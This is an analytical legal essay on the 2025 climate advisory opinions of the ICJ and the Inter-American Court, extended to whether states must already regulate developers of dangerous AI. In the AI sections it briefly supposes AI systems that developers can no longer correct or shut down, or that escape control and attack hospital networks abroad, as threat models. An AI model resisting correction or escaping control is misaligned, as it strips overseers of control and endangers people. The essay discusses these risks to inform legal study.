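The customary duty matters most because a state cannot escape it by leaving a treaty. On 27 February 2026 the United States notified the UN that it was withdrawing from the UN climate convention, effective February 2027 (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions*, 2025 casebook supplement, last updated August 2026). The customary duty will still require the United States to regulate American emitters (para. 409).

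### The state's own failure

To hold a state responsible, a court must find an act or omission that legally counts as the state's own. Lawyers call this step attribution. Climate scientists use the same word for estimating how much each of several causes contributed to an event. Participants in the ICJ case used the word in both senses, so the Court began by distinguishing them (para. 425).

A state acts through its organs, such as its parliament, ministries and courts, and whatever an organ does counts as the state's own act (para. 427). A private company is not an organ, so some governments argued that they could not be responsible for what companies emit. The Court replied that the question of attributing private conduct "does not arise" (para. 428). States have an obligation to regulate private actors, and a state is responsible for its own failure to meet that obligation.

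Suppose a private cement maker emits without any legal limit because the country's parliament, which knew the risk and could have capped the emissions, passed no law. Parliament is an organ of the state, so its omission is attributable to the state. The omission is also a breach if a diligent state in the same position would have imposed a cap. This reasoning does not require treating the cement maker as an arm of government or its emissions as the state's own.

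*The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Savaresi and McVey, 2025) describes this duty as entirely consistent with the Court's earlier judgments on environmental harm. The duty also has precedent outside environmental law. The Court cited its 1980 judgment on the US embassy in Tehran, which held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy from militants, although it did not treat their initial attack as Iran's own act. The reasoning doesn't depend on what the private party does, so it could apply to AI companies, but only if some rule obliges the state to act.

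The seabed chamber said in 2011 that a private body's conduct counts as the state's when the state empowers that body to act as its organ, or acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. Van Asselt finds it perhaps surprising that the ICJ left this possibility out, and points to state-owned enterprises that are major emitters. But state ownership alone would not satisfy either test as the chamber worded it.

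### Licences and subsidies

Governments also help companies to emit. IISD notes that the climate treaties do not spell out what states that produce fossil fuels must do. At the end of the hearings in December 2024, Judge Cleveland asked the participants what specific obligations they thought such states had. The Court gave a partial answer in paragraph 427, which says that a state may commit an internationally wrongful act by failing to take appropriate action on emissions, "including through" fossil fuel production and consumption, exploration licences and subsidies.

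A court can attribute a licence to the state more easily than it can attribute the absence of a law. A minister or an agency signs the licence, and the company could not lawfully explore for fossil fuels without it. A subsidy is also easier to attribute, because it comes out of public funds. The government cannot plausibly claim in either case that it did not know what the company was planning.

The Court said "may", and it did not hold that every new licence is unlawful. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* advises producing states to stop issuing exploration licences and approving new extraction projects if they want to avoid legal risks. That is sensible legal advice, but it goes further than the opinion. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wanted the Court to go further. In a joint declaration summarised by Savaresi and McVey, they concluded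 that states' obligations include phasing out their dependence on fossil fuels and answering for the downstream effects of production, licences and subsidies.

Hunter and colleagues give their students a case that shows how much the ICJ left open. A country is on course to meet its climate targets by capturing carbon and buying offsets abroad, while its state-owned oil company rapidly expands exploration for export. The country could cite the Court's statement that full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties suggests that a state substantially complies with its customary duties too. A vulnerable neighbour would reply that paragraph 427 lists fossil fuel production and licences as well as consumption. It could add that a project's environmental assessment must consider possible downstream effects (para. 298), which van Asselt takes to include burning the fuel in other countries.

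The neighbour's argument probably fits the text better. If only emissions at home counted, the Court would have had little reason to mention exploration licences. But it gave no test for when a licence becomes unlawful, and a judge would presumably have to consider the licence alongside everything else the state was doing.

If a court found a licence wrongful, the state might have to withdraw it, because the duty to stop a continuing breach may require a state to revoke the administrative or legislative measures that constitute the wrong (para. 447). Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, says this could mean cancelling oil and gas licences.

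### Harm with many causes

No power station, and hardly any country, noticeably changes the climate by itself. Several governments relied on this argument, and the ICJ addressed it both when it defined the duty and when it discussed responsibility for a breach.

The Court held that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of various states and of private actors under their jurisdiction, even where any one state's share is difficult to identify. States must therefore assess the possible cumulative effects of activities they plan or permit (para. 276 of the United Nations text). Emissions can trigger the duty to prevent harm even if they are "environmentally insignificant in isolation" (para. 277). Without this rule, a hundred small emitters could each truthfully claim that their own contribution made no difference, and the duty would bind none of them.

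On responsibility, the Court said that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present (para. 429). It accepted that many contributors may make it harder to decide how much harm one state's breach has caused. But it recalled its 2022 reparations judgment in *Armed Activities* (Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda), where it had said that responsibility for an injury with several causes should sometimes be divided among the actors (para. 430). Each injured state may bring a claim against each state in breach, without having to pursue them all together (paras. 430–431).

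Greenhouse gases suit this approach unusually well because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, and governments have reported their emissions for decades. A court would find it harder to divide responsibility for a hazard that has no common unit.

The Monetary Gold principle also poses a procedural obstacle. Under this principle, the ICJ will not decide a dispute if doing so means ruling on the legal interests of a state that is not a party to the case. A defendant could argue that the judges cannot determine its share of the damage without also ruling on the conduct of China, the United States and other emitters. Foster thinks the Court might have to deal with such objections, and that the outcome might depend on the exact legal issues in the case.

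### Breach without damage, compensation with proof

The Court said that a state is responsible for a wrongful act attributable to it "whether the act causes harm or not" (para. 433). Its examples of wrongful acts include failing to regulate emissions and failing to carry out an environmental impact assessment (para. 444). The duties to stop the breach and not to repeat it also apply regardless of harm (para. 445).

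The Court made this less clear in paragraph 429 by describing the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's obligations, which sounds as though harm were part of the definition. The wording may come from the General Assembly's question, which was about states that had already caused significant harm. Paragraph 433 states the general rule and is the safer guide.

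The Court held that states owe the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm from emissions to the international community as a whole, so any state may invoke a breach, even if it has not been injured (paras. 440–442). An uninjured state can ask for the breach to end and for the injured states to receive reparation, but it cannot claim reparation for itself (para. 443). Such a state also needs a court with jurisdiction, and the ICJ has jurisdiction only if the defendant has consented in some form.

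To obtain compensation, the injured state must also show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss (para. 436). Some governments had argued that nobody could ever prove such a link for climate change, and others that judges should presume it. The Court rejected both positions (paras. 434–435).

The Court divided the proof into two parts. The claimant must first show that human-caused climate change produced the event or trend, and then show how far a particular state's conduct accounts for the damage. Science can often settle the first part, and the Court noted IPCC data linking human influence to observed increases in heatwaves, flooding and drought. The second part must be established in each case (para. 437). The link is "more tenuous" than for a local source of pollution, but the Court did not think it impossible to prove (para. 438).

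The second part is harder than it appears from the emissions figures, because the wrong is the failure to regulate, not the emissions themselves. Foster points out that some of a state's emissions will have been lawful. Suppose a country's companies emitted 100 million tonnes, and diligent regulation would have held them to 80 million. On this reasoning, the breach accounts for only the extra 20 million, and a court has to estimate that figure by working out how much the companies would have emitted under laws the state never passed. The ICJ did not explain how to make such an estimate.

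The Court did accept that, where the extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a "global sum", a single figure within the range that the evidence supports (para. 454). Such an award may be small. In *Armed Activities*, as Foster recounts, the Congo asked for about 13 billion US dollars and received 325 million, or roughly 2.5 per cent. She suggests that a prudent reader of the climate opinion would expect a declaration that a state broke the law, perhaps with an inexact lump sum. The prospect of a large damages award is therefore a weak incentive for a government deciding whether to regulate an industry, and an order to change its laws is more realistic.

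### How much the ICJ asked of states

Commentators disagree about how much attention the ICJ gave to companies. Foster calls the obligation to regulate private actors the "golden thread" running through the opinion. Van Asselt finds the Court "rather restrained". He says the Court did not suggest that companies have climate obligations of their own, gave little detail about what states must require of them, and did not address what companies do abroad.

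Foster and van Asselt are closer than those phrases suggest. In *Business Actors*, a shorter working paper, Foster cites van Asselt in saying that the Court paid relatively little attention to private actors overall. She thinks this may even strengthen the opinion by keeping attention on governments. Van Asselt calls the Court's statements a helpful affirmation of the basic requirements and thinks hopes for detailed rules were unrealistic from the start. Foster's phrase is fair in that a state can hardly cut emissions without regulating private actors, who carry out most of the activities that emit greenhouse gases. But van Asselt is right that the Court left the content of that regulation largely open.

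His comparison is with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights. It answered questions from Chile and Colombia about the climate emergency in Advisory Opinion OC-32/25, published on 3 July 2025, twenty days before the ICJ's opinion. According to Savaresi and McVey, the Inter-American judges held that companies have an obligation to address the emergency and that states must regulate that obligation (para. 345 of OC-32/25). The judges also endorsed a UN working group's reading of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that the ICJ did not mention.

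The Inter-American Court then set out what it expects of states, as van Asselt reports:

- They must pass laws that make companies identify and address their climate impacts along the whole value chain, including emissions abroad.
- They must require companies to disclose their emissions.
- They must adopt rules against greenwashing and against corporate lobbying that undermines climate action (para. 347 for all three).
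- They must supervise companies more strictly when their activities create more risk, and the judges singled out fossil fuel producers and agro-industrial companies (paras. 350 and 353).

Picolotti, Zaelke and Luengo add, in an essay that Hunter and colleagues reprint, that high-emitting sectors, including cement, must undergo climate impact assessments. Independent, technically qualified bodies must carry out these assessments and consider cumulative and long-term effects. The Inter-American judges called the standard of care "enhanced" due diligence, while the ICJ and ITLOS called it "stringent".

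Part of the difference comes from the law that each court applies. The Inter-American Court interprets a human rights treaty for one region, and under a doctrine the court developed, many states there consider their domestic authorities bound by its interpretations. The ICJ was stating obligations for every country, and a detailed list would have been harder to justify as existing law. A government outside the Americas can use OC-32/25 as a model for regulating a risky industry, but the opinion does not show that customary law requires every item on the list.

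### The opinions in use

The UN Secretary-General transmitted the ICJ's opinion to the General Assembly in August 2025. An Assembly resolution can strengthen the case that states accept the law as the Court described it. In the opinion, the Court treated a 2022 Assembly resolution on the right to a healthy environment, adopted by 161 votes to none with 8 abstentions, as evidence that states accept that right (para. 392).

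National judges have begun to cite the opinion, mostly to interpret existing laws. The clearest case against a company is from Paris, where four NGOs, joined by the city, argued that TotalEnergies had left the emissions from burning its products out of the risk plan that a 2017 French law requires it to publish. TotalEnergies replied that the law did not cover climate change and that the company was not responsible for what its customers did.

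On 25 June 2026 the Paris court ruled that the word "environment" in the law includes the climate. It relied mainly on the law's drafting history and on European and international standards for business. Hunter and colleagues describe its use of the ICJ opinion as supplementary confirmation. The court gave TotalEnergies until 25 December 2026 to add the emissions at issue to its plan, and a pending appeal does not suspend that order. It refused to set reduction targets, which it considered a matter for the company's managers.

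A South African judgment comes closer to the ICJ's example of exploration licences. On 14 August 2026 the Constitutional Court reinstated an order invalidating an oil and gas exploration right along the Wild Coast, as well as the right's two renewals. The officials who granted the right in 2014 had, among other failings, not considered climate change or the precautionary principle. A lower appeal court had suspended the invalidity so that a later consultation could repair the grant, but the Constitutional Court's majority held that a later consultation could not do so. The majority cited all three climate opinions, but it was applying South African law, and the same flaws might well have invalidated the right without the opinions.

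The other rulings that Hunter and colleagues describe also concern governments:

- In Canada, the Federal Court struck out a constitutional climate claim in September 2025 because of drafting faults but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. It said that the ICJ's account of customary law can significantly influence how judges interpret domestic law.
- In the Netherlands, the District Court of The Hague used the opinion in January 2026, in a case about protecting the residents of Bonaire. It drew on the ICJ's reasoning that a state does not meet its obligations merely by adopting a policy on paper. An appeal is pending.
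- In Mexico, the Supreme Court revived a case in February 2026 about the government's failure to protect a national park. It cited the ICJ on the link between a healthy environment and human rights, and separately recognised the precautionary principle and a flexible burden of proof in environmental cases.

These are a handful of decisions in a large field. The Grantham Research Institute, whose figures Hunter and colleagues cite, counts more than 3,600 climate cases filed in 62 countries, 249 of them in 2025. More citations are likely, since ClientEarth (2026) has already sorted the opinion's key passages by topic for use in litigation. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, who was Vanuatu's lead counsel before the ICJ, and Jorge Viñuales expect the effect to build slowly, more through "repetition across ordinary sites of legal decision-making" than through one spectacular ruling.

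The duty's effect in domestic law will depend on each country's legal system. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that even a binding ICJ judgment against the United States did not by itself override the procedural rules of individual US states. An advisory opinion has a weaker claim to domestic effect because it is not binding.

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights may soon add to the case law. In May 2025 the Pan African Lawyers Union asked it what the African Charter requires of states in the climate crisis, with an emphasis on adaptation, a just transition and public participation. The request was still pending in August 2026.

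## The case that states must already restrain dangerous AI development

None of the rulings that cite the climate opinions concerns AI, so a lawyer arguing that states must already restrain AI developers has to derive the duty from general rules. She could start from the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, or from the customary duty to prevent significant harm, which obliges states to control what companies on their territory do to other countries.

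Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong started from the right to life. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has five steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it covers any threat to humanity's existence, not only threats to the environment.
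2. Extinction is the gravest harm there could be, and nobody could reverse it.
3. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause it, but the probability is not zero.
4. Under the right to life, states have positive duties to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, including threats that private companies create.
5. States must therefore regulate AI development now, without waiting for proof.

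Druzin and colleagues published the article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law* in March 2025, so they could use the ITLOS climate opinion but not the ICJ's. They said the existing literature had a gap on whether states have any such obligation.

### Precaution beyond the environment

Druzin and colleagues worry that a developer may fail to give an AI system the goals it intended, and may also lose the ability to correct the system or shut it down. If both happen with a system more capable than people, nobody can repair the mistake. They think this makes AI different from climate change, where a government can try a policy, watch it fail and try another. This matters legally because Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies to "serious or irreversible damage", and human extinction would be both serious and irreversible.

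They also concede that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all, which is a deeper uncertainty than not knowing how likely an accepted risk is. They think precaution is meant for such cases. They recall Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, telling climate negotiators "The proof, we fear, will kill us" in 1991, when the science was less settled.

The hardest part of the argument is showing that precaution is a general principle. States have written it into treaties and agreements on climate, air pollution, the sea, biodiversity, chemicals and biotechnology. World Trade Organization rules let governments take provisional measures on food safety when the science is insufficient. The EU's General Court has held that precaution also protects health and consumer safety, although the EU treaty mentions it only for the environment. Druzin and colleagues add that the Rio Declaration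 places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". If governments adopted precaution to protect people from the side effects of their own technology, it would be odd to drop it when a technology threatens people directly.

Druzin and colleagues cite the contrary authorities in their footnotes. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that precaution, at least outside environmental law, still awaited authoritative formulation. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that precaution applies in general international law only to the environment. For their own view, Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on particular subjects, European courts and respected textbooks. These are decent evidence that precaution is spreading, but they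 do not show that it binds every state on every subject.

Those who argue that states must already restrain dangerous AI development cite the ITLOS climate opinion to show that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. They quote paragraph 213, on acting without scientific certainty, but stop before the tribunal's reference to the best available science. The tribunal was applying a treaty that already required states to prevent marine pollution. Its opinion therefore supports the claim that a state may not plead uncertainty to avoid a duty it already has, but a duty to restrain AI developers has to come from another source.

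Even if the precautionary principle covers AI, it might only permit states to regulate it, not require them to. On this weaker reading, which Druzin and colleagues set out fairly, the principle protects governments that choose to act. In its 2001 asbestos decision, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a state may base health measures on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A country that kept a risky AI product off its market could cite that decision in its defence if a trading partner complained.

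The argument for the stronger reading, on which precaution requires action, relies partly on Judge Cançado Trindade's commentary on Principle 15, but he wrote only that precaution could "potentially" be an obligation. The argument also relies on EU judgments that require authorities to act once they learn of serious scientific information about a health risk. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle to support its finding of a violation where Romania had failed to assess industrial risks seriously and to inform the public.

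Druzin and colleagues would go further and put the burden of proof on developers, keeping AI products off the market until their makers understand the possible harm, including any threat to humanity's existence. Judge Weeramantry justified such a shift in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, on the ground that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. Druzin and colleagues accept that this reversal lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ refused it in Pulp Mills, but a state could owe a duty to regulate even if the burden of proof is not reversed.

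### The right to life and General Comment 36

The right to life binds parties to the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights under Article 6. Druzin and colleagues also consider it customary law, so it would bind states outside the Covenant too. Neither this right nor the UN Guiding Principles bind companies, so the argument depends on the state's positive duty to protect people from harm by others, much as the climate argument depends on the state's duty to regulate emitters.

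The main authority is the Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, which interprets article 6 of the Covenant. The Committee, a body of independent experts who monitor how states carry out the Covenant, adopted it in 2018. Its comments do not bind states, but the ICJ said in its 2010 Diallo judgment that the Committee's interpretations deserve great weight.

According to the Human Rights Committee, states must exercise due diligence to protect lives against private persons and entities. The duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state may violate article 6 even if nobody dies (para. 7). States must adopt appropriate laws against such threats (para. 18) and continuously supervise private bodies such as hospitals, transport companies and security firms (para. 21).

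Suppose a developer's own tests show that its next model gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, and the government has seen the results. On the Committee's reading, the government must respond even though the developer is private and no one has yet used the model to harm anyone.

Extinction is a harder case, because the Committee does not define "reasonably foreseeable", and it is unclear whether anyone can reasonably foresee an event that many experts think will never happen. Druzin and colleagues reply that a threat need not be imminent. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered dangers from sea level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. That decision helps their argument less than they suggest, since the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period left Australia time to protect the islanders.

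A better reply is that governments have named the threat themselves. Oliver Dowden, then the UK's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The White House's 2023 update to its AI research plan listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, among the long-term risks. These governments cannot easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable, though they can still say that they mentioned it as a possibility without finding it likely.

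The European Court of Human Rights uses a stricter test when someone threatens a particular person. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), it asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to that person's life. Druzin and colleagues consider this test too narrow for dangers to society at large and point to the court's judgments on dangerous activities. In cases about a waste site and a reservoir near homes, it held that the state's duty arose from the activity's potential danger to life. The court requires states to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of such activities.

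That list would fit AI developers well. But engineers understand how waste sites explode and reservoirs flood, so these cases mostly concern prevention. They show that a government must regulate a known hazard before it kills anyone, but not that it must regulate a hazard whose existence scientists dispute.

Druzin and colleagues rely on paragraph 62 of the General Comment, which they call an explicit endorsement of precaution. But the Human Rights Committee said only that states "should" pay due regard to the precautionary approach, in a paragraph about the environment. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that context and extend the point through the principle of effectiveness, under which judges interpret rights so that the protection works in practice. They argue that if a state may wait for proof of a threat that leaves no survivors, the right to life protects nobody from it. This argument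 is reasonable, but the Committee did not make it.

The Human Rights Committee came closer to AI elsewhere in the comment. It says states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation until it is clear that their use conforms with article 6 (para. 65). This is in effect a precautionary rule, with the burden on whoever wants the weapon, but it covers only weapons. The Committee also requires states to take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors (para. 66). If a government let a company release a system that could guide a private group through building such a weapon, it would have trouble showing that it had met this duty. The Committee also includes massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services among the disasters for which states should have contingency plans (para. 26).

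A case built on these paragraphs would be narrower than the one Druzin and colleagues make, and probably easier to win, because a lawyer could avoid the dispute about extinction and argue from harms that governments already recognise.

### Costs and benefits

Opponents say regulation would sacrifice assured benefits to avoid speculative harms. The law professor John McGinnis applies this argument to existential risk and would postpone regulating it until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, warn that precaution would slow innovation, economic growth and social progress.

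Druzin and colleagues answer that Principle 15 requires "cost-effective" measures, meaning the cheapest way of reaching a given goal. A cost-benefit analysis is used to decide whether the goal is worth its cost. On this view, a government that has to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe may choose mandatory testing over a ban because testing is cheaper, but it may not use AI's profitability as a reason to do nothing.

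Druzin and colleagues also draw on Cass Sunstein, whose book *Laws of Fear* (2005) McGinnis had cited against precaution. Sunstein objects to precaution as a general rule because action and inaction both carry risks, so a strict principle would forbid both. He makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, and there he favours an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" and a large margin of safety. Druzin and colleagues are right that his work gives little support to opponents of all AI regulation. But Sunstein's recommending a policy does not make it law. Someone who believes that the probability of catastrophe is known and tiny would also deny that the exception applies.

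Costs still matter under the right to life, because the Human Rights Committee asks states for reasonable measures "that do not impose disproportionate burdens on them" (para. 21). A government could argue that halting a major industry on disputed evidence is such a burden, but it could not argue this about requiring safety tests or asking a company for results it already has. The distinction between cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis therefore defeats the argument for doing nothing, but it does not settle how much safety a state must secure.

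Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to other researchers.

### People in other countries

An AI system trained in California could kill people in Kenya. Whether the United States owes those people protection under human rights law is disputed, because each party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights promises to protect everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The US government has long read this to cover only people who meet both conditions.

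The Human Rights Committee reads the duty more broadly. A state must ensure that activities on its territory are consistent with article 6 if they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad, and the Committee expressly includes the activities of companies based there (para. 22). Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their territory caused by activities originating within it.

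They conclude that the principle clearly covers AI, but other courts have been more cautious. In *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints by young people in Portugal about other countries' emissions, because those countries had no jurisdiction over them. The ICJ held in its 2004 opinion on the wall in the occupied Palestinian territory that the Covenant applies to a state's acts when it exercises jurisdiction abroad. That leaves open whether a state exercises jurisdiction over foreigners simply by failing to regulate a company at home. The Court's climate opinion discusses the territorial scope of human rights treaties (paras. 394–402) separately from the customary duty to prevent harm, which by its nature protects places outside a state's borders.

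The word "direct" may also exclude some AI harms. If a system escapes its developer's control and attacks a hospital network abroad, the impact is direct. The impact is less clearly direct if a criminal in a third country downloads the system, modifies it and uses it for the attack.

This dispute hardly matters for extinction, however. A threat to everyone on Earth is also a threat to everyone in the state where the developer works, and no government denies that it must protect people on its own territory. Whether the duty extends abroad matters for smaller disasters that strike only other countries, and for deciding who may complain.

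Druzin and colleagues count the human rights system's many courts and monitoring bodies as an advantage, because a complainant under other branches of international law may struggle to find a tribunal with jurisdiction. This advantage is smallest in the countries where it would matter most, the United States and China. The United States joined the Covenant in 1992 but has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints to the Committee, although another state that has accepted the inter-state procedure could bring a complaint. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the Committee cannot hear a complaint against China, and the argument must rest on customary law.

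### The argument after the ICJ opinion

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), appeared four months after the article. It weakens the first premise but supports most of the others.

Precaution is a guiding principle, so it cannot create a duty by itself, and wide acceptance would not have changed that. The Court found that sustainable development enjoys "continuous and uncontested universal recognition" but held only that it guides the interpretation of treaties and the determination of custom (para. 147). Druzin and colleagues tried to show that precaution is widely recognised, but even if they succeeded, recognition alone does not oblige states to regulate AI.

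The premises about extinction are stronger. Under the International Court of Justice's standard, states must take more care when the possible harm is graver, and no harm is graver than extinction. A government also can't dismiss the risk just because experts disagree, since it must seek the science it needs to assess that risk. But almost anything has some chance of happening, so a probability that is "not zero" doesn't meet the Court's lowest threshold. The argument needs plausible indications of danger.

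The Court counted the Covenant, which protects the right to life, among the law most directly relevant to climate change (para. 145) because states and human rights bodies have linked environmental protection with human rights since the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 (para. 144). They have no comparable history of linking AI with human rights.

The argument can still hold without its first premise if precaution has a smaller role. The duty would come from the right to life, due diligence would set the standard of care, and precaution would determine how early the state has to act. This version fits paragraph 294 of the climate opinion, which makes precaution an integral part of due diligence. The Human Rights Committee uses the same due diligence standard for threats from private companies.

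The International Court of Justice (ICJ) took parts of its due diligence standard for climate change from its 2007 genocide judgment, and a human rights body could similarly apply the standard's precautionary element to AI. But the ICJ was describing due diligence in environmental law, and the term may mean something else in human rights law. No human rights body is obliged to adopt the precautionary element, and one that did might change its low threshold.

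### The duty to prevent harm

The second argument does without human rights law and applies the reasoning of the climate opinion to AI companies:

1. Under customary law, every state must use the means at its disposal to keep activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm beyond its borders.
2. The duty arises from a risk of harm, before any harm has occurred.
3. A state that disregards plausible indications of a potential risk has not exercised due diligence.
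4. The activities include those of private companies, which the state must regulate and supervise.
5. There are plausible indications that developing the most capable AI systems could cause significant harm in other countries.
6. A state that hosts AI developers must therefore regulate them, and it is in breach if it disregards the risk.

Druzin and colleagues used the "plausible indications" test to support precaution, but they did not rest their case on this duty. Extending the duty to AI is an inference from an opinion about greenhouse gases. The ICJ stated the rules on risk, diligence and private companies for environmental harm, and whether the duty covers other harm is open to dispute. The claim about AI depends on evidence that no international court has examined.

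This argument has two advantages over the one from the right to life. The duty it relies on binds even states that have joined no human rights treaty, so China's position on the Covenant is irrelevant. Nobody has to prove that extinction is possible either, because a cyberattack that shut down another country's hospitals would be significant harm on any ordinary understanding. But states owe this duty to each other, so a citizen who feared a nearby developer could not invoke it before the ICJ.

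Druzin and colleagues argue that competition makes legal rules more necessary, although a government might reply that it makes restraint pointless because a rival country's companies would carry on. They describe companies and states as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be safer if all slowed down but each gains by pressing ahead, so no one can safely stop alone.

The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem with emissions. It accepted that unco-ordinated efforts by individual states "may not lead to a meaningful result", and treated this as a reason for a duty to co-operate (para. 141). Each state still had its own duty, even though others also needed to act. Druzin and colleagues cite an earlier example, the 2001 MOX Plant order, in which ITLOS told Ireland and the United Kingdom to co-operate in exchanging information about the risks of a British nuclear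 fuel plant. On this reasoning, a government worried about a rival's AI companies should regulate its own and seek an agreement covering the others. A reluctant government would answer that the customary duty to co-operate, as the Court stated it, also concerns the environment.

Harm from AI may be easier to trace to its source than harm from climate change. Climate damage comes from the combined emissions of many sources, but a single developer might cause a disaster with a single system. The dispute would then look more like the 1941 Trail Smelter case, in which an identifiable company on one side of a border caused damage on the other.

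The duty would also be strictest for the states where most of the leading developers are based. The International Court of Justice endorsed the view that a state with a well-developed economy and "highly evolved" structures of governance can be expected to take more care (para. 291). The United States could not argue, as a poor country might, that it lacks the specialists to examine an AI model.

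States have accepted some precaution towards AI without a court ruling. In 2017 the European Parliament called for safety evaluations of AI and robotics that comply with the precautionary principle. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding treaty on the technology's risks, requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Such instruments may help define what diligence requires, because the ICJ takes account of standards in both binding and non-binding texts (para. 287). But the convention leaves the decision on a ban to each government and does not specifically address existential risk. A government could cite it as evidence that states had the chance to accept a duty to restrain dangerous AI development and agreed to something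 much weaker.

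## The case against extending the opinions, and a middle reading

A government that does not want to restrain its AI companies can argue that the customary duty to prevent harm protects the environment, so a cyberattack on another country's hospitals falls outside it. It can also argue that both climate opinions rested on a scientific consensus, while AI researchers disagree about whether the gravest risks exist. If a court rejected both arguments, the government could still object that states have not agreed on a standard for judging its care, that it never consented to such a duty, and that holding AI back is dangerous too.

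### No agreed target

The ICJ had a treaty to work from when it considered how much care states must take over emissions. It read the Paris Agreement's primary aim as limiting warming to 1.5°C (para. 270). Each party writes its own climate plan, but the Court held that this discretion is limited because the plans together must be capable of meeting that goal (para. 245). At their 2023 climate conference, governments recognised that staying within 1.5°C requires global emissions to fall by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019 (para. 243).

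The Court also used these texts to help determine what customary law requires. It said that the climate treaties set standards that can help identify the diligence due in a specific case (para. 313), and that some decisions of the parties' conferences may do the same (para. 287). A conference decision may also be evidence of custom if it reflects what states do and what they believe the law requires (para. 288).

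AI has nothing comparable. States have not agreed what risk they will tolerate of a new model helping someone make a pathogen, or how thoroughly a company must test a model before releasing it. A court that found a state in breach would have to choose the standard itself, and the state would learn what the law required only when it read the judgment against it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest thing to a treaty benchmark, but it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union,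 which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three members must still ratify. China has not signed the convention.

Even in force, the convention would give judges few standards for assessing private developers' conduct. Article 3 lets each party decide whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies or address the risks in some other way. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway chose to apply the obligations, Ukraine chose to use other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. All three could therefore comply with the convention while holding their companies to different standards.

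This objection overstates how much the climate target settles, because a judge cannot simply turn a global goal into a figure for one country. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court held that the Netherlands had to cut its emissions by 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. Few courts have followed it, as Mayer (2026) points out in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*. Most thought that setting a national target was beyond a judge's role or competence. In his declaration on the ICJ opinion, Judge Nolte likewise rejected deriving fixed quantities from a state's customary duty alone, because courts would then have "to engage in climate policy".

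The duty is also older than any such target. The Trail Smelter tribunal had no agreed limit on sulphur dioxide, so it wrote its own rules for operating the smelter. An opponent can fairly answer that Canada and the United States had asked the tribunal to write them, and that nobody has asked a court to do the same for AI.

A better reply is that a court can apply parts of the duty without a target. A judge can tell whether a government asked what its companies' models could do, just as the ICJ could tell that Uruguay had not co-operated properly with Argentina over the mills. The objection is strong if a court is asked to cap the computing power used in training or to set an acceptable level of risk, but much weaker if the claim is that the government never investigated what the models could do.

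Governments also lose a possible defence when there is no benchmark. A state that fully complies with the climate treaties can offer that as evidence that it meets its customary duties (para. 314 of the United Nations text). Four judges added that compliance does not create an automatic presumption, but the argument is still useful. A state with AI developers has no treaty to comply with and would have to defend its conduct on the merits.

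### States that refuse to be bound

Treaties and custom both depend, in different ways, on what states accept. An opponent can therefore ask how the United States, where many leading AI developers are based, could owe a duty it keeps rejecting.

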